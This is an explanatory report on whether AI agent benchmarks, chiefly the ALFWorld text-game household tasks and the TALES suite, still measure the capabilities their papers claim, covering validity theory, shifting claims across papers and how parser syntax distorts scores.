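# Whether an AI agent benchmark still measures what its paper claims

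## Benchmarks, construct validity and text-based household tasks

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and reads the response until it finishes a task or runs out of attempts. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the result. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and methods, and developers quote the scores when they release a model.

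A paper that introduces a benchmark usually treats the score as a measure of some broader ability, called the target capability. If an agent completes 80% of a set of simulated chores, for example, readers may conclude that it plans well in unfamiliar surroundings. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so readers have to infer it from the number of chores completed. How well the score supports the inference depends on the tasks, the scoring rule and the test conditions, and this can change over the years even if the tasks stay the same.

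### From a capability to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and breaks each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems briefly, and the metric counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored one. The claim is the conclusion the benchmark's paper draws about how well models reason. An exact match between two numbers is very different from "reasoning", and every benchmark relies on a similar inference from its metric to its claim.

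Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the target capability. The term comes from psychological testing, where a "construct" is a trait, such as an aspect of personality, that no one can check directly. The same score can be strong evidence that a model solves school word problems but weak evidence that it reasons mathematically. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what was being measured, but only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it.

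A score can mislead because it depends on factors other than the target capability. Most tasks also require general skills such as following instructions, and about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required an output format that models can find hard in itself. A model that works out the right answer but writes it in the wrong format gets the same score as a model that couldn't work it out. Other factors can also raise a score, as when a model remembers a solution it should have had to find.

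A score can also mislead because the tasks leave out part of the capability. Psychologists say a test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Testers can detect an unwanted factor that affects scores by varying it while keeping the tasks the same, but they have to write new tasks to detect a missing part of the capability.

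Agents give a score more places to go wrong than a written test does, because each task comes with a working environment and the result may be a changed database or a moved object instead of a short answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe the path from ability to score as a chain:

target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive result

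Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the scoring rule marks an attempt as successful if and only if the agent completed the task. Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction.

An agent may pass a task through a shortcut, without the capability the task is meant to test. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. A capable agent may also fail because the task is impossible. In WebArena, a benchmark of website errands, limits on how often agents could contact the sites stopped them from finishing. Scoring can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a faulty repair to a program can pass because the tests miss some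 cases. Elsewhere, a correct answer can fail because its wording differs from what the scorer accepts.

These idealized definitions treat a capability as something an agent either has or lacks, which suits "can cancel a refundable ticket" better than "can plan". They are most useful when applied to one task at a time, by asking whether an agent could pass the task without the ability or fail it despite having the ability. Even if every task in a benchmark passes this check, the claim made about the benchmark can still be too broad. For example, a perfect test of fetching and washing objects would not show whether an agent can fold a shirt.

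### One episode of ALFWorld

In a text-based embodied task, an agent perceives and changes a simulated physical setting only through text. The best-known collection of these tasks is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which combines ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a visual simulator, with TextWorld, an engine for text games. It pairs each ALFRED scene with a matching text game so that an agent can learn household routines in text, with less computation, before trying them in the simulator. Work on language models has since mostly used only the text games.

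The engine keeps a list of facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed. A command such as `open microwave 1` is valid if the current facts allow it, and it replaces "closed" with "open" in the list. The engine then fills in a sentence template and sends the sentence to the agent, which sees only these sentences and never the list of facts.

One sample episode in Shridhar and colleagues' paper takes place in a bathroom. The opening text puts the agent in the middle of the room and lists the numbered fixtures it can walk to: six drawers, a countertop, two sink basins, a bathtub basin, a toilet and a few others. It does not list the loose objects. The text then gives the goal, "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin."

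The agent must first guess where a cloth might be. It goes to drawer 5, which is closed, types `open drawer 5`, finds a candle, and closes the drawer. It then tries `go to countertop 1`, and the game lists two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle. It picks up a cloth with `take cloth 1 from countertop 1`. It types `go to sinkbasin 1` and then `clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1`, a single command that stands for several smaller movements in the visual simulator. Heating an object at a microwave or cooling it at a fridge works the same way. The last two commands are `go to bathtubbasin 1` and `put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1`, after which the game prints "You won!" The episode takes nine commands, three more than an agent would need if it knew where the cloth was.

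If the agent had tried to clean the cloth while still standing at the countertop, the reply would have been "Nothing happens." The parser, which turns a typed command into an action or rejects it, gives the same reply to a misspelled command, a wrong object name and a sensible action in the wrong place. Shridhar and colleagues noted that this reply contains no useful feedback and that their own agent tended to repeat the command that had just failed. In the original design, the visual half of ALFWorld made up for the terse text, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TALES*, but an agent that works from text alone lacks that help.

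The reward is just as sparse, since the agent receives 1 when it completes the goal and nothing before that. In another sample episode, the goal is to put two remote controls in an armchair. Placing the first returns an ordinary confirmation, and the game ends only when the agent places the second. An agent that placed only one would score the same as an agent that never moved. The usual text score gives no partial credit, but for tests in the visual simulator, Shridhar and colleagues also reported a score that does. Under that score, an agent asked to put a hot potato on the countertop earned a third of the points for putting a cold one there.

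ALFWorld has six types of task. The count in the last column is the number of games in the standard test set.

| Task type | Example of a goal | After finding the object, the agent must | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a plate on the coffee table | carry it to the named place | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine a book under the lamp | hold it and switch on a lamp | 18 |
| Clean and place | clean the knife and put in the drawer | wash it at a sink or basin, then place it | 31 |
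| Heat and place | heat a mug and put on the coffee table | heat it in a microwave, then place it | 23 |
| Cool and place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | cool it in a fridge, then place it | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencils in the drawer | place it, then find and place another | 17 |

Those 134 games are the "unseen" set, which uses rooms that do not appear in the 3,553 training games. Another 140 "seen" games reuse training rooms with the objects moved around. Most papers that report a single ALFWorld score give the percentage of the 134 unseen games that the agent completed, so each game counts for about 0.75 percentage points. The unseen set has limited variety, because 75 of its games are cleaning, heating or cooling tasks, which follow the same plan with a different appliance.

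"Unseen" also had a precise meaning in 2020, when the agent had learned from the training games and no other household simulation. For a language model trained on much of the internet but not on the 3,553 games, the difference between the two sets is much less clear.

### Four other environments and the TALES suite

ALFWorld belongs to a larger family of text games, and four relatives appear beside it in the literature.

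TextWorld, the engine ALFWorld runs on, also generates its own games. Its makers intended it for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A typical example is a cooking game in which the player finds the ingredients of a recipe, prepares them as instructed, and earns a point for each part completed. The easiest version has one room and one ingredient, and the hardest in common use has twelve rooms and three ingredients.

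TextWorldExpress reimplements many of the same scenarios and runs about a thousand times faster, but its parser is stricter. It also includes small exercises in arithmetic, sorting and map reading.

ScienceWorld sets tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum, such as melting lead. The agent must find the lead, say which substance it is working on, and change its state. Tasks can often be done in more than one way. For example, an agent can heat things in the kitchen oven or in a blast furnace in the workshop. It can also make a task impossible to complete, and then it has to reset the game.

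Unlike the other benchmarks, Jericho uses games that people wrote to entertain other people. Its 54 games include the *Zork* series, a horror story called *Anchorhead*, and *9:05*, which follows an office worker through a morning. The shortest solutions take 17 commands and the longest more than 500. The games share no rules or vocabulary, so what an agent learns in one may be useless in another.

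Cui and colleagues combined all five environments into a suite of 122 games called TALES. They complained that earlier research groups had each adjusted the games or the prompts in their own way, so scores on nominally the same environment did not agree. TALES therefore uses one plain harness. A harness is everything around the model in a test: the prompt, any tools or memory, the handling of its output, and the limit on its commands. The three-sentence TALES prompt tells the model that it is playing a text game and should aim for the highest score, that it should reply with a single short phrase such as `get lamp`, and that `help` may list the available commands when it gets stuck. The model receives no solved examples or list of valid moves.

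| Environment | Games in TALES | Average length of a reference solution | Points before the end | Agent can get stuck for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 commands | yes | yes |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | yes | yes |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | no | no |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | yes | yes |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | yes | yes |

In TALES, an agent can issue up to 100 commands per game. That is about seventeen times the length of a typical ALFWorld solution, but less than a fifth of the length needed to solve the longest Jericho games. The TALES score is the plain average of all 122 game scores, each from 0 to 100, so Jericho carries 44% of the weight and ALFWorld 10%.

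Between November 2024 and October 2026, Cui and colleagues tested 76 model configurations, nearly all five times per game. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, so OpenAI's o3 at low, medium and high reasoning effort counts as three. They did not test every model the same way. Several recent Claude models submitted their commands through a software tool, because in plain text they tended to keep writing and invent the game's replies. The researchers tested the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only on Jericho, for up to 500 commands, and left out the easier environments.

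The suite also has an entrance test, a game of Simon Says in which the agent repeats the command it has just read or works through a list from memory. Cui and colleagues advise against running the rest on a model that fails it. Average scores on this game correlate at 0.79 with the overall TALES score, partly because nine of the 122 games in the overall score are versions of Simon Says. Testing the basic skill alone is sound because it leaves fewer possible explanations for a failure in a harder game.

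TALES takes its 12 ALFWorld games from both the seen and the unseen sets. Papers label results on these 12 games and results on the standard 134 as "ALFWorld", but the two are different measurements.

### Fixed tasks, changing conditions

The 134 test games date from 2020. Almost everything around them has moved since then.

The first agent to attempt these household tasks was a small network that Shridhar and colleagues trained to imitate a rule-based expert. They had tried reinforcement learning first, but it failed because the agent had to compose its commands word by word. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. Much of the difficulty for that agent was producing a valid command at all. A current language model already has fluent English and extensive knowledge of kitchens, so the same tasks measure something else.

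Methods have also changed. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld to study how many commands an agent should carry out before it looks at the results. They trained a model on the ALFWorld tasks, gave it nine decisions per game with up to eight commands in each, and restricted the first command of each decision to the admissible commands, the environment's list of every command it would accept at that moment. They also dropped the pick-two tasks, on which their model still succeeded less than 10% of the time after its first stage of training. These choices are reasonable for a study of timing, but they mean that the resulting percentage cannot be compared directly with a TALES score, for which a model without this training is tested on all six task types with a three-sentence prompt.

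Meanwhile, training data keeps growing. The ALFWorld paper includes three complete solutions in its appendix, and Cui and colleagues have released more than 47,000 transcripts of agents playing the TALES games. Any training data collected from the web may include some of these solutions and transcripts.

The software that runs the games can also change. According to a February 2019 entry in TextWorld's changelog, commands that generated one game in an earlier version might generate a different one in the new version. ALFWorld's default package contains only the text version, according to its installation notes, so researchers who want the paired visual world must request it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers freeze the environment at release and make the whole setup reproducible. TALES does this in part by assigning a new major version number whenever its games or scoring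 change. That number doesn't cover the models being tested, though, and once a company withdraws a model from service, nobody outside the company can rerun the test on it.

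## Stating what the paper claimed

The first step in checking a benchmark is to find out what its paper concluded from the scores, because a score can only be checked against a particular claim. It helps to write down the target capability, the tasks that represent it, the scoring rule, the comparison and the conclusion. Most papers name the capability in the abstract and give the tasks and scoring rule in the sections on data and experiments, sometimes in a footnote. The comparison may be with people, random guessing or an older method, and without one a figure such as 71% means little. It's best to copy the conclusion word for word, because a paraphrase can easily make it broader.

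### The original claim of ALFWorld

Shridhar and colleagues hypothesized that an agent could learn general facts about homes, such as where people keep apples or that a sink is for washing, through "abstract language, unconstrained by the particulars of the physical world". This knowledge would help it carry out physical tasks in rooms it had never seen. To test the idea, they built an agent called BUTLER, which has three parts. One reads text and writes commands, another turns camera images into the sentences that the text game would have printed, and the last turns commands into movements. They trained the text part in the games and then ran the whole agent in the visual simulator.

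The paper's four research questions all concern training. They are whether practice in an interactive game works better than recorded demonstrations, whether skills learned in text carry over to the simulator, whether the agent can follow goals that people wrote in their own words, and whether starting in text works better than training in the simulator from the outset. The main score was the percentage of goals completed in the simulator. The main comparisons were with agents that had learned in other ways or worked from images alone.

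The paper concluded that "reasoning in textual space allows for better generalization to unseen tasks" and makes training faster. This conclusion is about how to train an agent, and it rests on results from the simulator, although BUTLER performed much worse there than in the text games. The score in the text games alone was an intermediate result.

### What later papers claim with the same games

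*ReAct* (2022) changed how these games were used by testing an agent on them without ever running it in the simulator. The paper introduced a way of prompting a language model to write out its reasoning between commands, and used ALFWorld as one of two "language-based interactive decision-making tasks". The agent's best run completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best run without written reasoning and 37% for BUTLER. The 37% comes from a later part of the 2020 paper, where Shridhar and colleagues tested BUTLER's text component on its own.

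The gap between 71% and 45% is good evidence that written reasoning helped this model in these games, but it doesn't show what ability the 71% measures. BUTLER had to use the games to learn where household things are kept, whereas *ReAct* recommends ALFWorld because language models can use their "pretrained commonsense knowledge". *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) pointed out that researchers had begun using an environment meant for training agents as evidence that language models can reason.

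Since then, papers have named a wide range of capabilities. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) presents ALFWorld as "designed to assess" how well language-model agents perform "multi-step decision-making", which was not its designers' stated aim. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) repeats the description almost word for word. But the earlier paper gives the number of tasks as 4,639 and the later one as 3,827, which is the total of the training, seen and unseen sets in the 2020 paper. Taking a benchmark's description from a recent paper risks copying such errors along with the claim.

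Other papers make stronger claims about ALFWorld. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) says it "tests long-horizon planning", and *LifeMem* (2026) says it tests "embodied reasoning and planning". *ProLoop* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method for planning robot tasks.

| | The 2020 paper | Later language-model papers |
|---|---|---|
| Target capability | applying "abstract, text-based policies" in a visual simulator | "multi-step decision-making", "long-horizon planning" or "embodied reasoning and planning" |
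| Tasks | text games for training, matching simulator tasks for the main test | usually the text games alone |
| Scoring rule | percentage of goals completed, mainly in the simulator | percentage of text games completed |
| Comparison | agents trained in other ways | other models, prompts or training methods |
| Conclusion | training in text "allows for better generalization" | the new method plans, reasons or decides better |

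Using only the text games is reasonable, since they are cheap and easy to run. But the 2020 results are evidence about transfer, so a paper that claims to measure planning needs separate evidence. The wording of this new claim also needs checking against what an agent does in the games.

The word "embodied" fits the text games least well. They have no camera images and no arm to move, and they let an agent put some objects into containers that would be too small for them in the simulator. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ALFWorld to represent "embodied physical environments", but its training method treats two situations as the same only when their text descriptions match exactly.

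"Long-horizon" is also doubtful, because the ALFWorld games in TALES take about six commands on average to solve. *ProLoop* relies on difficulty labels from another benchmark suite, AgentBoard, where 110 of the 134 games are labeled hard. The hard games have four subgoals and the easy ones have three.

"Planning" has more support, since an agent must find an object, change it and deliver it in the right order. But the rule-based expert that BUTLER imitated needed only a fixed list of subgoals for each type of task. For a heating task, the list was to find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination and put the object down. A model that works out this list for itself is doing some simple planning. *M-Plan* (2026) reports a 99.3% success rate for its planning method, but an agent that searches well and follows six short lists of subgoals could score as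 high as an excellent planner.

Some recent papers make claims that are closer to what they test. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) uses the unseen games to test whether agents can "reuse learned interaction strategies across changing environments". *GTR-Turbo* (2025) tests models that take images as input, and removes ALFWorld's text descriptions so that the models can't rely on text instead of the images. By contrast, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) correctly states that the benchmark was originally meant to study "cross-modal transfer", but then uses the text version.

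### ScienceWorld and Jericho

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) set out to test "scientific reasoning abilities". At the time, the best models could already answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions in school science exams, but the researchers wanted to know whether the models understood the answers or were retrieving them. So they put an agent in a simulated kitchen and told it to melt ice, rather than asking it what happens to ice on a stove.

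ScienceWorld has 30 tasks on 10 topics, with about 7,200 variations that change the substance, the starting place or the contents of the rooms. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for subgoals. The best agent averaged 0.17, and the paper concluded that current models could not reason about basic science "in a grounded and reusable manner". Although the paper's title is a question about whether an agent is smarter than a fifth grader, the results table compares only programs.

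The low scores don't fully support that conclusion. Wang and colleagues observed that agents also had trouble finding their way between rooms and keeping liquids in containers, so an agent could fail before it reached any science. Not every task tests science, either. In one, the agent has to find any non-living thing and put it in a box, and a program that picked valid commands at random scored 0.63, higher than every trained agent.

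The benchmark does include matched tasks that test the claim more sharply. In one version, the agent must find out whether a named object, such as a metal fork, conducts electricity. In the other, the object is "unknown substance B", so the agent can't look up or remember the answer and has to build a circuit. An agent that relies on stored facts should do better with named materials. The best agent in 2022 scored 0.07 with named materials and 0.20 with unknown ones. That gave no sign of retrieval, but the scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. The comparison would be more informative with a model that can complete most of the tasks.

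In the Allen Institute for AI article *evaluating scientific discovery agents*, Peter Jansen said that ScienceWorld became much more popular a year or two after its release, as models caught up. Later papers have mostly kept its scientific claim, with some changes. *LifeMem* groups ScienceWorld with ALFWorld under "Embodied Action" and counts a task as successful only if the agent earns every point, so an agent that completes most of an experiment gets none of the credit it would get under the original rule. *NeSyFS* (2026) says the benchmark emphasizes "hypothesis testing", which describes the conductivity tasks well but not the task of finding an animal.

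The first claim for Jericho, in the workshop abstract *Solving Interactive Fiction Games*, was that success in the games "requires human-like language understanding, commonsense reasoning, planning, and deduction skills". In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) made the more modest claim that the games are a good "testbed" for studying agents that use language. They tested agents on 32 games, divided each score by the maximum for that game, and averaged the results. The best agent reached 10.7%, and one that chose at random from 11 common commands reached 1.8%. Some points therefore require none of the skills listed in the abstract. In the game *Advent*, every agent finished with 36 points, the score a player starts with.

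Hausknecht and colleagues trained their best agent on each game separately, for about 1.6 million interactions, and then scored it on the same game. They wrote that this did not demonstrate general game playing, and proposed training agents on other games and keeping Jericho's supported games for testing. In TALES, Cui and colleagues test language models that have had no such practice in each game. The TALES percentage therefore measures what a model can do in a game with the knowledge it already has, while the 2019 percentage measures how much an agent learned from long practice in one game.

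### How often papers define and defend their claims

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark papers provide the information needed for this kind of check. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and selected 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to screen out off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

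The papers defined their target capability in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition most researchers would accept. A contested definition can still be useful if the paper states it plainly, because readers then know which meaning of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" the score refers to.

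A paper could count among the 53.4% that offered evidence of validity merely by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. About a third of the papers included a comparison with human performance, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. That omission matters even more for agents, because the same model can succeed at a game in one run and fail in the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that papers typically report ALFWorld success as an average over tasks despite this variation.

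These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only papers that introduce or substantially change a benchmark, so it doesn't measure how often later users make new claims about old benchmarks. It would also have missed this report's main examples, because the abstracts of the ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho papers contain neither "LLM" nor "language model".

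### Matching the evidence to the claim

A paper that overstates its claim may still have good evidence for a narrower one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

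Salaudeen and colleagues judge a claim by first asking whether it concerns something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or an abstract construct. They then ask whether the test measured the same property that the claim is about, and whether the claim can be inferred directly from the measurement or only by way of a construct. "This model completes 90% of the unseen ALFWorld games" is a claim about a criterion, and the score supports it directly. "This model could plan a household robot's work" relies on the construct of planning, so it needs much more support.

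They also list several kinds of validity, each covering a different question about a score. The last column of the table below applies each kind to the claim that ALFWorld measures planning.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Does any task force an agent to abandon a plan and make another? |
| Criterion: predictive | Does the score predict later outcomes? | Do higher-scoring models go on to plan real chores better? |
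| Criterion: concurrent | Does it agree with a validated test under the same conditions? | Does it agree with an established planning test? |
| Construct: structural | Does it reflect the structure of the capability? | Does one percentage hide separate skills, such as searching and ordering steps? |
| Construct: convergent | Does it correlate with other measures of the same capability? | Do models that do well here also do well on other planning benchmarks? |
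| Construct: discriminant | Can it tell distinct capabilities apart? | Can it tell planning from knowing the command syntax? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does it hold in other simulated homes? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Do researchers neglect skills that the games leave out? |

### Three accounts of valid measurement

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a measurement valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts and argues that the oldest suits language models best.

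In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and to observable tasks, which together form a "nomological network". For example, psychologists expect reasoning to correlate with working memory and to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores fit this pattern. If ALFWorld measures planning, models that do well on it should also do well on other planning tests, and its scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated skills. A positive correlation with other planning tests is weak evidence on its own, because stronger models are often better at many things.

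Samuel Messick's 1989 account of validity, which Michael Kane later refined, is about the inferences people draw from a score. If a model completes 90% of ALFWorld's 134 games, people might infer that it would complete about 90% of new games of the same types, then that it can plan household tasks, and finally that it is fit to direct a household robot. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the score may justify the prediction about new games without justifying the decision to let the model direct a robot. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

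Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account of validity is the most demanding. The capability must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. For ALFWorld, this means planning must be a real property of the model, and one model must score higher than another because it plans better. If the higher score came from a solved example in the prompt, the score would not be a valid measure of planning, even if it correlated with every other planning test.

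Freiesleben argues that Borsboom asks for too much. It's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave as if it were reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. One could refuse to talk about models' capabilities until there is better evidence, but Freiesleben thinks such talk is too useful for describing and predicting behavior. One could also define a capability as the behavior itself, but that would remove the causal part of Borsboom's account, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

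He complains that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people do with a score and leave open what it measures. Even Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The network addresses this question without requiring proof that reasoning exists inside a model. It is also easier to test with models than with people, since researchers can run the same model on many benchmarks.

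Freiesleben suggests that researchers draw up the network before writing any test. They would then build a benchmark for each task in it, check whether the scores correlate as expected, and revise the benchmarks or the network if they don't. He suggests starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities, because readers will take "reasoning" to mean what it means for people. In his outline, planning is one part of reasoning, alongside tasks such as logical syllogisms and number sequences. ALFWorld could therefore contribute to a measure of reasoning but could not be one by itself.

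Defenders of the causal account have a good reply in Borsboom's statement that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two text games, for example, may rank models in the same order because both reward correct command syntax. A researcher can test this by changing only the syntax, without a theory of what planning is inside a model. Freiesleben answers that if a capability does cause the scores, systematic correlations will follow, so the network is at least a necessary check. That is right, but the experiment is still the better way to rule out a particular rival explanation.

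The inferential account can also be defended against the charge that it leaves the capability undefined, because someone who only wants to know whether a model will complete more games of the same kind doesn't have to settle what planning is. Freiesleben accepts that his account would need help from this tradition if attention turned to the legal and ethical implications of scores. To some extent it already has. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

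Freiesleben acknowledges that the network has its own difficulty, because when scores don't fit the expected pattern, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In people, that combination would cast doubt on the tests, but it may be how these models work. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature.

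Freiesleben also reports that some writers regard the three accounts as complementary, which is the most useful view for someone judging a single ALFWorld score. The inferential account is the best place to start because it breaks a paper's conclusion into steps that a reader can check. The reader can then test some of those steps with experiments on the prompt or the syntax, and others with correlations between benchmarks.

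## Separating the capability from the command syntax

An agent in a text game can act only by typing a command that the parser accepts. Suppose it has found a mug, heated it and carried it to the correct, open cabinet. It types `put mug 1 in cabinet 1`, but the parser accepts only `put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1`, so nothing happens. If the agent never finds the accepted wording, it gets the same zero as an agent that never found the mug. A low success rate may come from poor planning or from trouble with the command syntax, and the rate alone can't show which.

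### The cost of a preposition

The mug example is based on a real fault. Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, noticed that ALFWorld's `put` command needed the literal string "in/on" and failed with "in" or "on" alone. They wrote a rule that converted either word to "in/on" before the command reached the game, then compared results with and without the rule, using two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. They tested both ReAct and their own agent, StateAct, which extends ReAct's written reasoning with reminders of the goal, the agent's location and what it is holding.

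| Agent | GPT-3.5 version | Games completed, original parser | Games completed, with the rule | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0301 | 51.9% | 68.2% | 16 |
| ReAct | 1106 | 40.7% | 63.7% | 23 |
| StateAct | 1106 | 50.4% | 77.0% | 27 |
| StateAct without written thoughts | 1106 | 63.0% | 64.4% | 1 |

Using the 1106 version, ReAct completed 31 more of the 135 games with the rule than without it. (Rozanov and Rei count one more test game than the original paper.) Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

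The rule also reversed the conclusion about whether reasoning helps the agent. Removing the written thoughts seemed to raise StateAct's score by 13 points under the original parser, but lowered it by 13 points once the rule was added. The version without thoughts gained only two games from the rule, so it had apparently been writing "in/on" correctly almost every time. Rozanov and Rei suspect that long written thoughts interfere with the agent's use of unusual syntax.

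The syntax problem also distorted comparisons between methods. AdaPlanner, which uses code-based prompts, avoided the problem because it turns the model's output into game commands by pattern matching. Its published score with the 0301 version was 75.6%, 24 points ahead of ReAct under the original parser. The conversion rule alone cuts that lead to 7 points, so about two thirds of AdaPlanner's apparent advantage in planning came from how it handled one command.

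### Strict and tolerant parsers

Parsers differ in how they handle a nearly correct command and in what they print when they reject a command. Cui and colleagues recorded both for the five environments in TALES.

| Environment | Accepts near matches | Explains a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | yes | yes |
| TextWorldExpress | no | yes |
| ALFWorld | no | no |
| ScienceWorld | yes | yes |
| Jericho | yes | yes |

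If the parser accepts near matches, an agent loses nothing by wording a command slightly differently. An informative reply to a failed command usually shows whether the parser didn't recognize the wording or the action wasn't possible. From the reply "the cabinet is closed", for example, an agent can tell that its wording was fine and that it should open the cabinet.

ALFWorld is the only one of the five with neither property. After "Nothing happens.", an agent has to guess what went wrong, which is harder because the game has rules it may not expect. For example, an agent can hold only one object at a time. If it needs two pencils and tries to take the second while holding the first, it may blame its wording and waste several commands rephrasing a correctly worded command.

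In every environment except TextWorldExpress, an agent can use one step to type `help` and see the accepted command forms. In TextWorldExpress, `help` only repeats the goal.

The range of possible commands gives some idea of how much a parser can demand. To finish *Zork1*, one of the Jericho games, an agent needs commands of up to five words, and the parser recognizes 697 words. According to *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (2020), this allows about 164 trillion strings at every step:

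697⁵ ≈ 1.64 × 10¹⁴

Researchers who trained agents from scratch reduced this number with templates. The agent picks one of the game's 237 templates, such as `put [blank] in [blank]`, and fills in at most two words. That leaves about 115 million possibilities:

237 × 697² ≈ 1.15 × 10⁸

An agent that uses templates doesn't have to learn the game's grammar, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could. Li and colleagues went further in their study of timing by having the model choose whole commands from a fixed list, so it can't misword one. They built the list from the training games alone, so the model also can't issue a command that first appears in a test game.

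These totals measure the difficulty for an agent that tries words at random. Nearly all of the 164 trillion strings are nonsense that a language model would never write. A model is much more likely to write a sensible English sentence that the game doesn't accept, and how often that happens depends more on the parser's tolerance than on the size of its vocabulary.

### `put` or `move` in ALFWorld

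Published ALFWorld prompts use different commands for placing an object. *TRAD* (2024) uses `put object in/on target`, while *AutoContext* (2025) uses `put [object] in_on [object]`. The prompt in *LifeMem* (September 2026) states that the command is "ALWAYS" `move <object> to <location>` and forbids any other format. The capitals suggest that models kept writing something else. Yet *EfficientSkill*, published two months later, gives its agent an advice file that still uses `put`, and the agent completed 93.6% of its test games.

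Perhaps ALFWorld's developers changed the accepted command and some research groups kept the older version. The prompts aren't enough to confirm this, because a harness may translate a command before the game receives it, as Rozanov and Rei's did. The setups also seem to differ in other ways. According to the advice file in *EfficientSkill*, `use` doesn't work, but *LifeMem* lists it as an available action. The project's README, by Shridhar and colleagues, doesn't mention a change from `put` to `move`. It is therefore unclear whether or when the game itself changed, and whether prompts written for `put` now fail.

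The placement command is worth checking because five of the six task types, covering 116 of the 134 standard test games, end with placing an object. If a parser rejected the form given in the prompt and the agent never found another that worked, the agent could complete only the 18 games that involve examining an object under a lamp. It would score at most 13%, however well it planned.

Anyone running the benchmark can check in a few minutes whether their copy uses `put` or `move`. The sample program in the README retrieves the admissible commands at each step, so a tester can pick up an object, walk to an open container, and see which form the list contains. Typing the other form will show whether the parser accepts it as well. The answer is worth publishing with the version number, because the README's installation command doesn't specify a version and installs whichever release is current.

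### Replies that contain more than a command

A model can also fail by writing too much. In TALES, several recent Claude models invented the game's replies, sometimes continuing to the end of the game. The harness sends each model reply to the game unaltered, so the parser received a long invented passage instead of a command. The models then relied on the invented events as if they had happened, so one overlong reply could harm many later decisions.

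Cui and colleagues measured this problem for Claude Opus 4.8 on Jericho, where 478 of 1,100 replies (43%) continued in this way. On matched runs, the highest score reached averaged 38.9% when the model submitted its commands through a software tool and 5.3% when it didn't. The tool has one field for the command, and only that field's contents go to the game. Using it required one extra sentence in the prompt.

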